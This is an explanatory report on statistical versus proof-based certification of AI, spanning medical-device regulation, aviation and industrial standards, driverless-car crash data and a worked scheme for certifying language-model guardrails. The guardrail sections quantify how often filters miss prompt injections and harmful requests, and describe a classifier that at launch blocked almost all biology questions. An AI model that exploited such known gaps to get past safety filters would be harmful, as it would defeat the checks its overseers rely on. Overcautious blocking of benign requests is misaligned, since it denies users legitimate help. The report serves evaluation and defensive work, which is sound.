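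Changes by the supplier are a more immediate problem. A maker may intend to sell a locked model, but the model is not locked if the supplier can alter it. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that the supplier's model affects when a device refuses to answer, so an update to that model could change the device's results on S.2 even if the maker changes nothing.

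The FDA asks which contractual and technical measures would help makers detect and respond to these updates. A maker could rerun a test every night and compare the scores, which would quickly reveal a large change. But a change that affects 1 in 1,000 conversations has about a 61% chance of affecting none of the questions in a 500-question test, and repeating the same questions the next night would not help much. The device would also be using the new model before the test ran.

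A contract that fixes the model version and requires notice before any change is better, because the device maker can test the new version before patients use it. This works only while the supplier keeps the old version running. Once that version is retired, the maker would have to repeat the premarket benchmarks on the replacement. The FDA suggests that a change control plan could set out this process in advance.

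### The public comments

The FDA received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing doctors and other care providers want developers to be responsible for the devices' safety and performance, arguing that developers are best equipped to evaluate them. The experiments in which clinicians followed wrong AI advice support these groups' reluctance to have clinicians act as the main safeguard. But a developer that rents its model from a supplier can evaluate only part of what it sells, so making it responsible works better if suppliers have to disclose changes.

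The American Medical Association called for risk-based oversight that protects patients while supporting responsible innovation. That position is broad enough to fit most versions of the FDA's proposal. Patients and device companies also commented, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026).

When the FDA asked in 2025 how to measure AI devices in practice, patients wanted stronger reporting after sale, while device companies asked the agency to rely on its existing rules, MedTech Dive reported. According to RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*, manufacturers' groups considered the quality-system rules that companies already follow sufficient. If companies maintain that position while accepting lighter premarket requirements, the FDA would have less evidence both before and after sale.

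## Where do other industries accept statistics in place of proof?

Aviation authorities and industrial engineers accept measured performance as evidence for a machine-learning model mainly where a failure would do limited harm. For more dangerous functions, they still rely on a documented development process whose requirements most learned models cannot meet. Driverless cars are the exception, because a learned system drives them even though a single mistake can kill.

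### Civil aviation

Aviation rules base the permitted rate of a failure on the worst effect it could have. A failure that could destroy the aircraft must happen less than about once in a billion flight hours, while one that slightly increases the crew's workload may happen about once in 1,000.

Nobody can measure the strictest failure rate by testing, so for software the authorities ask for evidence of how it was developed. Under DO-178C, a standard that the US body RTCA published in 2011, the worst effect of a failure determines a software level from A to E, and the level determines how much work the developer must document. At the higher levels, the developer traces every requirement to code and every line of code back to a requirement, and shows that the tests exercise all of the code. DO-178C sets no failure rate for software because RTCA did not trust any method of measuring one. Certifiers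 infer from careful, traceable work that the software will very rarely fail, without proof that it is correct.

Neither check works on a neural network, as Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. Nobody can trace a requirement to particular weights. Test coverage doesn't help, because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test case can achieve 100% coverage.

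The authorities have responded by starting with the less critical functions. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, quote the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) as initially accepting only applications whose learned parts are below levels A and B. The industry's draft standard for machine learning, ED-324/ARP6983, has the same limit, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). The draft also covers only models that learn from labelled examples and don't adapt in use.

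The table sets these limits beside the number of failure-free hours that the rule of three would require at 95% confidence.

| Worst effect of a failure | Permitted rate per flight hour | Software level | Failure-free hours needed | Learned components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 1 in 1 billion | A | 3 billion | Excluded for now |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | B | 30 million | Excluded for now |
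| Major | 1 in 100,000 | C | 300,000 | Covered by the draft |
| Minor | 1 in 1,000 | D | 3,000 | Covered by the draft |

A hundred aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year would accumulate 300,000 hours in one year but need a century to reach 30 million. The limit on learned components therefore falls roughly where testing stops being practical. This may be a coincidence, because the regulators and committees attribute the limit to limited experience and a lack of accepted methods.

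The best-documented US case is at level D. Collins Aerospace built a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, who can ignore a bad recommendation. The company and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) agreed on what evidence would show compliance. Collins described the network's design, training data and operating conditions, and supplied test results. The network replaces an algorithm that needs much more computing, so engineers can presumably run that algorithm to get the right answer for any test case. Few learned components have such a reference to be tested against.

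The two authorities disagree about how much weight to give the development process. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA is concerned about the draft standard's emphasis on how developers build a model, and wants more evaluation of the finished model. The FAA's list of properties to demonstrate includes the expected error, a statistical level of confidence, and how much the output changes when an input changes slightly. The committee has also moved some way towards statistics. In their slides, SAE International and EUROCAE describe safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance", which would be an unusual way to describe safety in conventional flight software.

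Besides a test score, EASA also expects an applicant to give a quantified limit on how much worse the model may do on new data, and to show that the data represent the conditions of use. Its 2024 guidance covers only models that are "frozen" at the time of approval. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) adds that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. This agrees with the experiments in which doctors followed wrong advice.

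None of this is settled. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that EASA published its first proposed AI rules in November 2025 and was still preparing responses to the comments in September 2026. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. The draft standard was due in June 2026, but the responsible working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, gives a target of 31 December. EASA (2026) has already proposed guidance on systems that operate with no person present, so its technical guidance is well ahead of its binding rules.

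### Industrial control

Factories and chemical plants use safety functions such as a system that shuts down a boiler when the pressure gets too high. The general standard for them, IEC 61508, defines four safety integrity levels. A function that is seldom needed may fail on up to one in ten demands at level 1, but on fewer than one in 10,000 at level 4. By the rule of three, about 30,000 failure-free demands would support even level 4, and an engineer can simulate that many pressure rises. A function that works continuously is much harder to test, because at level 4 it must have fewer than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours, which would take 300 million hours to demonstrate.

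These rates apply to hardware that wears out or breaks at random, whereas a software fault causes a failure every time the same conditions recur. IEC 61508 addresses software faults mainly by listing recommended development techniques, and it advises against using AI to correct faults at levels 2 to 4. But an annex also describes how to use a record of failure-free operation as evidence for existing software. The inputs must have the same distribution as in future use, the runs must be independent, and no failure can go undetected. Industrial engineers had therefore written down a statistical method, and most of its conditions, before anyone proposed using it for neural networks.

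The main document on learned components in this field is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). It puts the lack of a specification first among the problems of verifying AI, and sorts AI technology into three classes:

- Class I: engineers can develop and review it under existing safety standards. A simple linear function whose parameters an engineer chose by hand is an example.
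- Class II: existing standards are not enough, but extra tests and methods can fill the gap.
- Class III: no known set of methods reduces the risk sufficiently.

Deep-learning models usually fall into class II or III, while the code that runs them can be in class I. The support a model needs also depends on its role, and is greatest when the model makes decisions inside a safety function. A model that engineers have fully separated from the safety function can even keep learning while in use.

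An ISO/IEC technical report allows a target failure rate for core functions where "absolute proof is not possible". The developer derives the target from the goal for the whole system, justifies it, and chooses a test set large enough for the target and the confidence level. The reasoning is much like that of the FDA's rule for glucose monitors, except that the developer sets the number. The report is advice and contains no requirements, and it notes that some safety standards forbid AI outright.

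A successor is meant to contain requirements. DIN, the German standards body, lists both AI within a safety function and conventional functions that keep an AI system safe among the subjects on its project page, *Artificial intelligence*. The comment period for a draft of the successor's third part, which gives examples, closed in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC.

### Road vehicles

Car makers follow ISO 26262, which adapts IEC 61508 to road vehicles. It grades each hazard from A to D by how severe the injuries could be, how often the situation arises and how easily the driver could avoid harm. The last factor is hard to apply to a car without a driver. The standard deals with malfunctions, but a learned model can miss a pedestrian while every part works as designed. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards of that kind.

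ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) extends this work to learned components. It requires an assurance argument, which is a structured explanation of why the evidence shows that the system is safe enough. It covers both numerical targets and qualitative arguments, as well as data from cars in use and the approval of a model after retraining.

UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous vehicles first published in 2020, likewise requires a structured argument, called a safety case, with independent assessment. It sets no maximum crash rate, so a company can comply without the driving data needed to show how its cars compare with human drivers.

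### What 270 million driverless miles show

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND estimated how many miles driverless cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. The American road death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a driverless fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. To measure the death rate to within 20%, a company would have to observe about 96 deaths, which at the human rate would take 8.8 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not show that the cars were safe before the public began to use them.

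Waymo, the largest US operator of driverless taxis, has driven almost exactly that first distance. It analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans…* (2026).

The evidence on injuries is strong. Kalra and Paddock used a rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, at which human drivers would have about 208 injuries over that distance. An 82% reduction would leave about 37, and chance is very unlikely to produce a gap that large. The comparison could still be biased, because Waymo made it and chose which human drivers were comparable. Human drivers also fail to report many minor crashes, but that would make the human rate look too low and understate Waymo's advantage.

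The evidence on deaths is much weaker. At the national rate, human drivers would have about three deaths in 270 million miles. If Waymo's cars had none over that distance, this would barely support the claim that they are no worse than average, and could not show that they are 82% better. But in January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and a person in another vehicle died. The Waymo was not at fault, but the human rate also includes deaths in crashes involving blameless drivers. Counting one such death raises the distance needed to show that the cars are no worse than average from 275 million to about 435 million miles. City streets also have fewer deaths per mile than rural roads, so a fair comparison for a city taxi would use a lower human rate and require still more driving.

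An average over all these miles also doesn't show how the cars will behave in an unusual situation. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Fortune reports that Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but kept giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions, so an analysis of injury crashes would not count these events. By the end of the month the company had also issued two safety recalls, one of them still without a fix, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

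### Six conditions

The cases so far suggest six conditions under which regulators accept statistics. A test gives a valid estimate of the error rate only if the inputs in use resemble those in the test, someone can observe which outputs were wrong, and the version in use is the version tested. Even then, the rate may be too high to tolerate, since testing seldom establishes a rate much below 1 in 10,000 when people have to judge the answers. Such a rate is acceptable only if each failure does limited harm or a fallback can prevent the harm. Finally, an identifiable company has to answer for the product, because somebody must correct or withdraw it when the estimate turns out to be wrong.

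| Condition | IDx-DR | Collins's altitude adviser | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs like those tested | One camera, and patients like those in the trial | A defined range of flight conditions | Mostly, on city streets; less so on freeways |
| Limited harm per failure | The disease is slow, and a later screening may find it | A poor choice of altitude | No, a crash can kill |
| Observable outcomes | In the trial, but seldom in clinics | Yes, if engineers can run the older algorithm | Yes, for crashes |
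| Fallback | Retest or refer if the program gives no result | The pilot decides | The car can stop, though not safely everywhere |
| Stable version | Locked | Fixed after training | No, the software changes often |
| Answerable party | The maker | Collins | Waymo |

Waymo's changes of version matter less than they seem to for injuries, because its fleet collects new evidence so fast. If the average ride is five miles, half a million rides a week cover 10 million miles in four weeks. Average human drivers would have about eight injuries over that distance, so a new version no safer than they are would soon stand out. The same fleet would need about two years with each version to collect enough evidence about deaths.

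Driverless cars are harder to reconcile with the other cases because their failures can kill people. One explanation is that they replace human drivers, who kill people at a known rate. A car that crashes less often than a person makes driving safer, even if it sometimes kills someone. An aircraft's flight controls, by contrast, replace earlier controls that almost never failed, so a learned replacement that failed once in a million hours would make flying more dangerous. The condition for accepting statistics should therefore probably be that either a failure does limited harm or the component replaces something measurably worse.

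The other, less flattering explanation is that US regulators let the cars onto the road before the 270 million miles of evidence existed, because the cars had to carry passengers to produce it. Federal law has no approval step like the FDA's for a new car. Makers certify their own compliance with safety standards, and states such as California issue permits in stages. This was defensible because the first fleets were small, crashes were easy to observe, and a regulator could withdraw permission for one kind of road, as California did in November.

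IDx-DR also only partly meets the condition that errors be observed in use, because clinics seldom learn which patients' disease it missed. A careful trial beforehand can make up for this as long as the patients and cameras stay much the same as in the trial.

### The case for guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers think that statistics will never be enough for the most capable AI systems. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose that AI in high-stakes uses should come with a quantitative guarantee. This would need three parts:

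- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world
- a safety specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which produces a proof, open to inspection, that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

A guarantee can be a probability. For example, a verifier might prove that a system controlling a power grid has less than a one in a million chance per year of causing a blackout, if the grid behaves as the verifier's model of it describes.

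The six conditions help explain the proposal's appeal. A very capable system may meet inputs unlike any in its tests, and one failure might do enormous harm that no fallback could reverse. A developer can't measure the rate of such failures by letting some happen. The proposal therefore calls for the kind of assurance that aviation requires at level A, but for systems much harder to specify than flight controls.

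Critics reply that the world model cannot be good enough. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that a proof is about symbols, and covers the physical world only as far as the symbols describe it accurately. For threats such as an engineered disease, someone would have to model human biology in great detail and measure its starting state precisely. A simple bound shows why this matters:

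P(harm) ≤ P(harm, if the model is right) + P(the model is wrong)

Suppose a proof limits the first term to 1 in a billion, but the second term, the chance that the model omits something important, is 1 in 1,000. The total can then be as high as about 1 in 1,000, and a better proof would barely change it. To reduce the second term, engineers have to compare the model with the world, which means collecting a sample and accepting the limits of sampling.

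Defenders of the proposal reasonably argue that, for narrow tasks, the model doesn't have to predict exactly what will happen, as long as the range of possibilities it allows includes the actual outcome. A drone's stopping distance can allow for the worst plausible wind, and a run-time monitor can check that measurements still fit the model. This argument doesn't extend easily to an AI that talks to people, because a model that allowed for everything a reader might do with an answer would rule out almost every answer.

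### What cheap proofs change

Both sides of this dispute formed their views when formal proofs were slow and expensive to write, and that changed in 2026. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* describes how dozens of AI agents took 24 days to produce a computer-checked version of a proof that fills about 15,000 pages as written by humans. Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* reports that agents working under one researcher did the same for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

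This strengthens the parts of the proposal that depend on the verifier. The objection that such long proofs take too much work to write is now much weaker. Developers could also use proofs that are easy to produce on ordinary software much sooner than on advanced AI. A company that once proved only a short monitor correct might now prove an entire dosing program or flight controller correct, and so deterministically verify more of its product.

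The objection about the world model still holds almost entirely. Fermat's Last Theorem was stated exactly centuries before it was proved, but "shows pneumonia" still has no exact statement. AI agents could draft specifications and world models too, but someone would have to judge whether a draft means what people want and matches reality, which a proof checker cannot do. Even if proofs took less work, they could not establish a property that a network lacks. Most of the verification competition's queries about the small text filter ended in a counterexample, and more work on proofs would not change those results. Developers would have to train a better network, or accept a failure rate and measure it.

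## How would a language-model guardrail be certified on this model?

A developer who accepts that a guardrail will sometimes fail has to measure how often it fails, in a way that a certifier can check. The FDA's practice for medical devices suggests the steps: state the intended use, agree on the right answers, set the pass marks, run the test, plan for changes and keep monitoring performance. Most of these steps also apply to a guardrail, but the numbers are very different because harmful requests are much rarer than disease.

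### What the certificate covers

An intended-use statement for a guardrail would name the policy it enforces, the model it protects, the languages it handles and the people who will use the chatbot. A narrow statement might say that the guardrail blocks requests for help with making weapons, made in English, Spanish or Hindi by adult members of the public to one version of one chatbot.

An error rate is hard to interpret without such a statement. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested four dedicated guardrails on about 1,200 items from six public benchmarks, about half of them harmful. Google's ShieldGemma missed 50.2% of the harmful items, but its policy covers only four types of harm, so it was never meant to catch much of what it missed. A certificate for those four types might be justified even though a general one would not be.

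The certificate must also fix everything that affects the guardrail's answers. Many guardrails are general-purpose LLMs that follow a written instruction, and small changes to that instruction can change their answers. Hu tested four LLMs on three benchmarks and swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag". In four of the 12 model-benchmark combinations, the swap reversed which kind of error the model mostly made.

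A guardrail can also fail because its output limit is too low. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, limited the output of three reasoning models to 16 tokens (short pieces of text). None of them returned a valid score in 100 attempts, because they reached the limit before answering. If the surrounding software treats a missing score as "safe", every message without a score gets through. The certified version should therefore include the instruction, the threshold and the output limit, and it should block any message that doesn't receive a score.

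### Deciding what is harmful

At least two adjudicators independent of the developer would fill the role of the expert readers in the IDx-DR trial. They would label each prompt using a written rubric with examples of borderline cases, without seeing what the guardrail did. A third adjudicator would settle disagreements.

A rubric can also set the threshold at which an answer counts as harmful. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) had LLMs write criteria for each test question and grade the answers. An answer counted as harmful if it met at least half as many criteria as the answer from a model without safeguards. This rule is easy to repeat, but a certifier would have to agree that half is the right fraction and check the LLM graders against human graders.

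The labels in public benchmarks are probably not accurate enough for certification. Hu had two LLMs relabel 150 items and measured their agreement with the benchmarks' own labels using Cohen's kappa, on which 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The LLMs scored 0.89 and 0.87. When half the items are harmful, a kappa of 0.89 means disagreement on about one item in 18. That is good agreement for this kind of work, but the disagreement rate is more than five times the 1% miss rate that a guardrail's maker might hope to show. *CourtGuard* (2026) gives examples of benchmark items that are labelled "safe" but, according to the paper, break the policy, including an answer that agrees to write fake news meant to cause panic. Adjudicators would have to re-examine every apparent error and a sample of the apparent successes.

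### The test and the pass marks

The test prompts must be new to the guardrail. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) covers ten guardrail models from seven organisations and reports a 57.2% drop in performance on prompts that did not come from public benchmarks. It suggests that the guardrails' training data may have included benchmark items. A certifier should therefore keep the prompts private and replace them after use.

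The guardrail needs one acceptance criterion for harmful prompts it misses and another for benign prompts it blocks, as in the FDA's proposed scope test (S.2). Suppose the certifier requires 95% confidence that the guardrail catches at least 98% of harmful prompts, and 95% confidence that it blocks at most 0.6% of benign ones.

In the test, the guardrail catches 990 of 1,000 harmful prompts and blocks 100 of 20,000 benign ones. The binomial bound puts its true catch rate at 98.3% or higher and its rate of wrong blocks at 0.59% or lower, so it passes.

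Now suppose the chatbot receives 10 million prompts a day, of which 1 in 10,000 is harmful.

| | Prompts a day | Blocked | Let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1,000 | 990 | 10 |
| Benign | 9,999,000 | about 50,000 | about 9,949,000 |

The guardrail misses about 10 harmful prompts a day, or 17 if its true catch rate is at the lower bound. It also blocks about 50,000 benign prompts, so fewer than 2% of its blocks are correct. The corresponding figure for IDx-DR was 73%. It was higher because 24% of the patients in the trial had the disease, whereas only 0.01% of the prompts here are harmful.

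### Moving the threshold

The developer's gain from moving the threshold depends on how the guardrail's scores are distributed. The table assumes that the scores of harmful prompts and those of benign prompts form two bell curves of equal width, placed so that one threshold gives the results above.

| Benign prompts blocked | Harmful prompts caught | Missed a day | Wrongly blocked a day | Share of blocks that are correct |
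|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 88.2% | 118 | 1,000 | 47% |
| 0.05% | 94.6% | 54 | 5,000 | 16% |
| 0.5% | 99.0% | 10 | 50,000 | 1.9% |
| 2% | 99.8% | 2 | 200,000 | 0.5% |

Each increase adds more wrong blocks per extra harmful prompt caught than the one before. Going from 0.01% to 0.05% adds about 60 wrong blocks per extra catch, going from 0.05% to 0.5% adds about 1,000, and going from 0.5% to 2% adds about 19,000.

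Hu combines the two errors in a formula for the average cost of a guardrail's mistakes:

*R* = (1 − *π*) × FA + *π* × *λ* × Miss

Here *π* is the share of prompts that are harmful, FA is the share of benign prompts that the guardrail flags, Miss is the share of harmful prompts that it lets through, and *λ* is how many wrong blocks are as bad as one miss. With the figures in the example, a guardrail that blocks 0.5% of benign prompts is better than no guardrail only if *λ* is above about 50. A *λ* that high might be hard to defend for a policy against rudeness. For a policy against weapons, *λ* could be in the millions, and even the strictest threshold in the table might be too lax. Testing can't determine *λ*, so whoever sets the acceptance criteria is also deciding, openly or not, how bad a miss is compared with a wrong block.

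### Results by language and topic

Suppose the 1,000 harmful test prompts were in ten languages, with 100 in each, and the guardrail missed a total of four prompts across nine of the languages and six in the tenth. It still caught 990 of 1,000 overall, but only 94% in the tenth language, with a lower bound of 88.5%.

A certifier could require a minimum in every language, but this takes far more data. Suppose the lower bound has to exceed 97% in each of ten languages, and the guardrail truly catches 99% of harmful prompts in all of them. With 300 harmful prompts per language, it can miss at most three in each. It has about a 65% chance of passing in a given language, but only about a 1% chance of passing in all ten. With 1,000 prompts per language, it would nearly always pass in all ten, but the maker would need 10,000 adjudicated harmful prompts, and more if they were also divided by topic.

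Published evidence of this kind is uneven. *Poly-Guard* (2025) breaks down guardrails' errors by risk category within fields such as law. Hu's benchmark has no breakdown by dialect or group and is entirely in English, so it could not support a certificate for the three languages in the example above.

### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

The test in the example checks a threshold that the developer has already chosen. Conformal methods choose the threshold from data, with a guarantee that holds for a finite sample and any distribution of scores. They need a locked guardrail that scores each prompt, a calibration set of labelled prompts that were not used to train the guardrail, and a target error rate *α*.

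Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, use the simplest version, which limits wrong blocks. For a new prompt *x* and *n* benign calibration prompts, the method calculates

*p*(*x*) = (1 + number of calibration prompts that score at least as high as *x*) / (*n* + 1)

and blocks the prompt if *p*(*x*) is no greater than *α*. With 1,999 calibration prompts and a target of 0.5%, it blocks a new prompt if at most nine of them score as high. If the new prompt is benign and comes from the same source as the other 1,999, it is equally likely to take any of the 2,000 places in the ranking. Its chance of being in the top ten, and so of being blocked, is 10 in 2,000, or 0.5%. Tied scores can only make that chance smaller.

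Conformal risk control extends the idea to other kinds of error. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) defines risk as the average of a loss, a number that is high when the model does badly. For a guardrail, the loss can be 1 for a missed harmful prompt and 0 for a caught one. If *m* is the number of misses among *n* harmful calibration prompts, the developer picks the most permissive threshold at which

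(*m* + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ *α*

With 1,000 harmful prompts and a target of 1%, this allows nine misses. The miss rate is guaranteed to be at most 1% only on average over many possible calibration sets, so one unlucky set can still produce a threshold that misses more than 1%.

Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues proposed a stricter method in *Learn then Test* (2021). It starts from the hypothesis that a setting is unsafe, meaning its true miss rate is above *α*, and accepts the setting only if the calibration data reject that hypothesis. The chance of accepting any unsafe setting is then at most *δ*. If the developer chooses the best of several settings, the simplest form of the method tests each at *δ* divided by the number of settings, because each additional test is another chance for an unsafe setting to pass by luck.

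The table shows how many misses each method allows in 1,000 harmful prompts for a target of 1%, with *δ* at 5%.

| Method | Promise | Misses allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal risk control | Miss rate of at most 1%, averaged over calibration sets | 9 |
| Learn then Test, one setting | 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most 1% | 4 |
| Learn then Test, best of 20 settings | The same, for whichever setting the developer keeps | 1 |

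If the settings are thresholds on one scale, the developer can avoid dividing *δ* among them by testing the strictest threshold first, then looser ones, and stopping at the first failure. The tests by language also don't require dividing *δ*, because the guardrail has to pass all of them.

### Results on real filters

*Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) applies Learn then Test to guardrails that have no score to adjust. The guardrail is a general-purpose LLM that answers only "block" or "allow", so the settings to compare are different wordings of its instruction. In the paper's simpler method, another LLM writes 20 instructions. The method certifies those whose miss rate is below the target with 90% confidence, then keeps the certified instruction that lets the most benign prompts through.

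The tests covered two LLMs, two sets of prompt injections and three target miss rates, for a total of 12 cases. In four cases, the first method could not certify any of the 20 instructions. A second method, which uses limited feedback from the calibration data to write better instructions, found one it could certify in all 12. Every certified instruction had a miss rate within the target on fresh test data.

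But the targets were lenient, at 10%, 20% and 30%. With GPT-5.4 mini as the guardrail and a 10% target, the second method's instruction missed 1% of the injections in one dataset but blocked 22% of the benign text. At the 30% target, it missed 18% and blocked 11%. Meeting the worked example's 1% target would take much more data. At 90% confidence, with 20 instructions to choose from, even an instruction that missed nothing would have to be tested on 528 harmful prompts.

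Bista and colleagues tested their method on about 8,000 emails, using phishing and spam as stand-ins for harmful prompts. Their target was to wrongly flag 1% of legitimate emails. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the classifier, an ordinary threshold flagged 4.0% of legitimate emails. The conformal threshold flagged 0.8%, but the share of bad emails caught fell from 93.8% to 87.5%. With GPT-4o, the share caught fell from 88.7% to 56.4%, which Bista and colleagues consider too low to use. GPT-4o gave only ten different scores, so the method had few thresholds to choose from and had to use a very strict one. The guarantee covers only wrong flags, so the share of bad emails missed still depends on the classifier's quality.

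*C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) certifies the output of a whole system. A guardrail checks each claim in an LLM's answer as the LLM writes it, and the LLM rewrites any claim that the guardrail considers unsafe. In every setting tested against a 10% target, the measured risk stayed below the target. But a guardrail model, by default Meta's Llama Guard 3, scored the harm, and Hu found that Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items. If it missed the same share here, a measured rate of 10% would mean a true rate of about 15%. Adjudicators matter so much because the mathematics can be right and still certify the wrong quantity.

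All these guarantees assume that future prompts resemble the calibration prompts. When Bista and colleagues calibrated a classifier on legitimate emails from one collection and tested it on another, it flagged 2.1% of the legitimate emails, twice the target. Jawad and colleagues warn that a change in the mix of attacks, the users or the underlying LLM can invalidate a certificate, and that the guarantee does not cover people who adapt their requests to the guardrail.

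### Error rates of guardrails in use

Few published guardrail figures come close to the worked example on both kinds of error. The table covers products and open models that developers can use today, and two generations of Anthropic's classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the older generation.

| Guardrail | Tested on | Harmful items missed | Benign items blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
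| Llama Guard 3 | Six benchmarks (Hu) | 34.5% | – |
| ShieldGemma | Six benchmarks (Hu) | 50.2% | – |
| PIGuard | Injections hidden in documents (Jawad and colleagues) | 15% | 14% |
| PIGuard | Direct injections (Jawad and colleagues) | 8% | 0% |
| Prompt Guard | Injections hidden in documents (Jawad and colleagues) | 13% | 22% |
| Prompt Guard | Direct injections (Jawad and colleagues) | 7% | 86% |
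| Google's Model Armor | Injections hidden in documents (Jawad and colleagues) | 94% | 2% |
| Google's Model Armor | Direct injections (Jawad and colleagues) | 72% | 2% |
| Constitutional Classifiers | 5,000 conversations on Claude.ai | – | 0.38% more refusals |
| Constitutional Classifiers++ | Anthropic's live traffic | – | 0.05% flagged |

Prompt Guard's results depended heavily on the test, as it blocked about a fifth of the benign items in one dataset and nearly all of them in the other. The figures for Model Armor come from researchers who were comparing it with their own method, and a customer might get better results with other settings. Even so, nobody should assume that a commercial guardrail catches most attacks until they have tested it on the intended traffic.

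Anthropic's figures are for real traffic, so they are better evidence about wrong blocks. The older figure, an increase of 0.38%, is only 19 of 5,000 conversations, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 0.6%. The newer system's 0.05% includes any correct flags, so its rate of wrong blocks on that traffic was at most a tenth of the rate in the worked example. But a flag rate doesn't measure how many harmful requests got through. Cunningham and colleagues studied that separately with more than 1,700 hours of deliberate attacks, but those don't give a miss rate for ordinary use.

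### A weaker model as the fallback

Wrongly blocking a request does less damage if the user still gets an answer. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model's abilities, and the development of advanced AI. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that when a classifier triggers in the company's apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user is told. Developers who use the model through the programming interface get a refusal with a reason, unless they have set up a fallback.

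No one has proved Opus 4.8 safe, unlike the backup controller in an aircraft. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that the model lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests, so the argument is that it can do less harm. A certifier would also have to test that claim about the weaker model.

The fallback allowed Anthropic to set a very cautious threshold. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a deliberate "safety margin" in which the classifiers block requests that are probably benign. This margin is larger than in any of Anthropic's earlier launches. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis saw Fable 5 fall back to Opus 4.8 on roughly 8% of the tasks in its index of useful work. Those tasks were presumably legitimate, though a benchmark probably contains more science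 and programming than ordinary traffic does.

### Retraining under a change plan

At launch, the biology classifier blocked almost all biology questions, and Anthropic soon changed it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), published in August, reports that the company rewrote the rules defining what the classifier should block, produced new training data from them, then retrained and checked the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%.

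A change plan like the FDA's could cover part of this. If the maker retrains the guardrail on more data under the same policy, the plan can specify in advance that the new version must meet the original bounds on fresh prompts and perform no more than a stated amount worse than the best version so far. Changing the policy should require a new certificate because, like the new reference standard in the FDA's ventilator example, it changes which answers are right.

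Anthropic says that the new classifier still "generally" triggers on harmful content and on research that people could use for good or harm. That may well be true, but a plan would have required a number instead of "generally". The maker would also have to set the threshold again. Bista and colleagues recommend that, after any change to the model or its instruction, the maker freeze the new version, score a fresh calibration set and only then put the version into use.

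### Monitoring by sampled review

Reviewers can easily measure wrong blocks. The guardrail in the worked example blocks about 51,000 prompts a day, and a reviewer who reads 1,000 of them will find about 19 that should have been blocked. That sample is large enough to estimate the number of wrong blocks to within about 1%.

Misses are much harder to find, because each day only 10 harmful prompts are among the nearly 10 million that the guardrail lets through. Someone who read 1,000 of those at random every day would find one miss about every 2.7 years. Reading the prompts that the guardrail almost blocked is more efficient. Under the bell curves used for the threshold table, the 100,000 prompts just below the threshold contain about seven of the ten daily misses. Reading a random 1,000 of these a day would find about one miss every two weeks, and each would represent about 100 misses in the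 full count. This method would still not find harmful prompts with very low scores.

An automatic alarm can monitor the scores without labels. Leong compared the most recent scores with a reference set and detected 86.8% of simulated changes. When the comparison used the latest 100 messages, detection took about 40 messages on average. But the simulated changes were mostly a switch from benign to harmful prompts. In the worked example, a window of 100 messages would contain a harmful prompt only about 1% of the time, so this kind of alarm could detect a surge in attacks but not a slow loss of accuracy. False alarms were more than five times as common on mixed traffic until Leong recalibrated the alarm.

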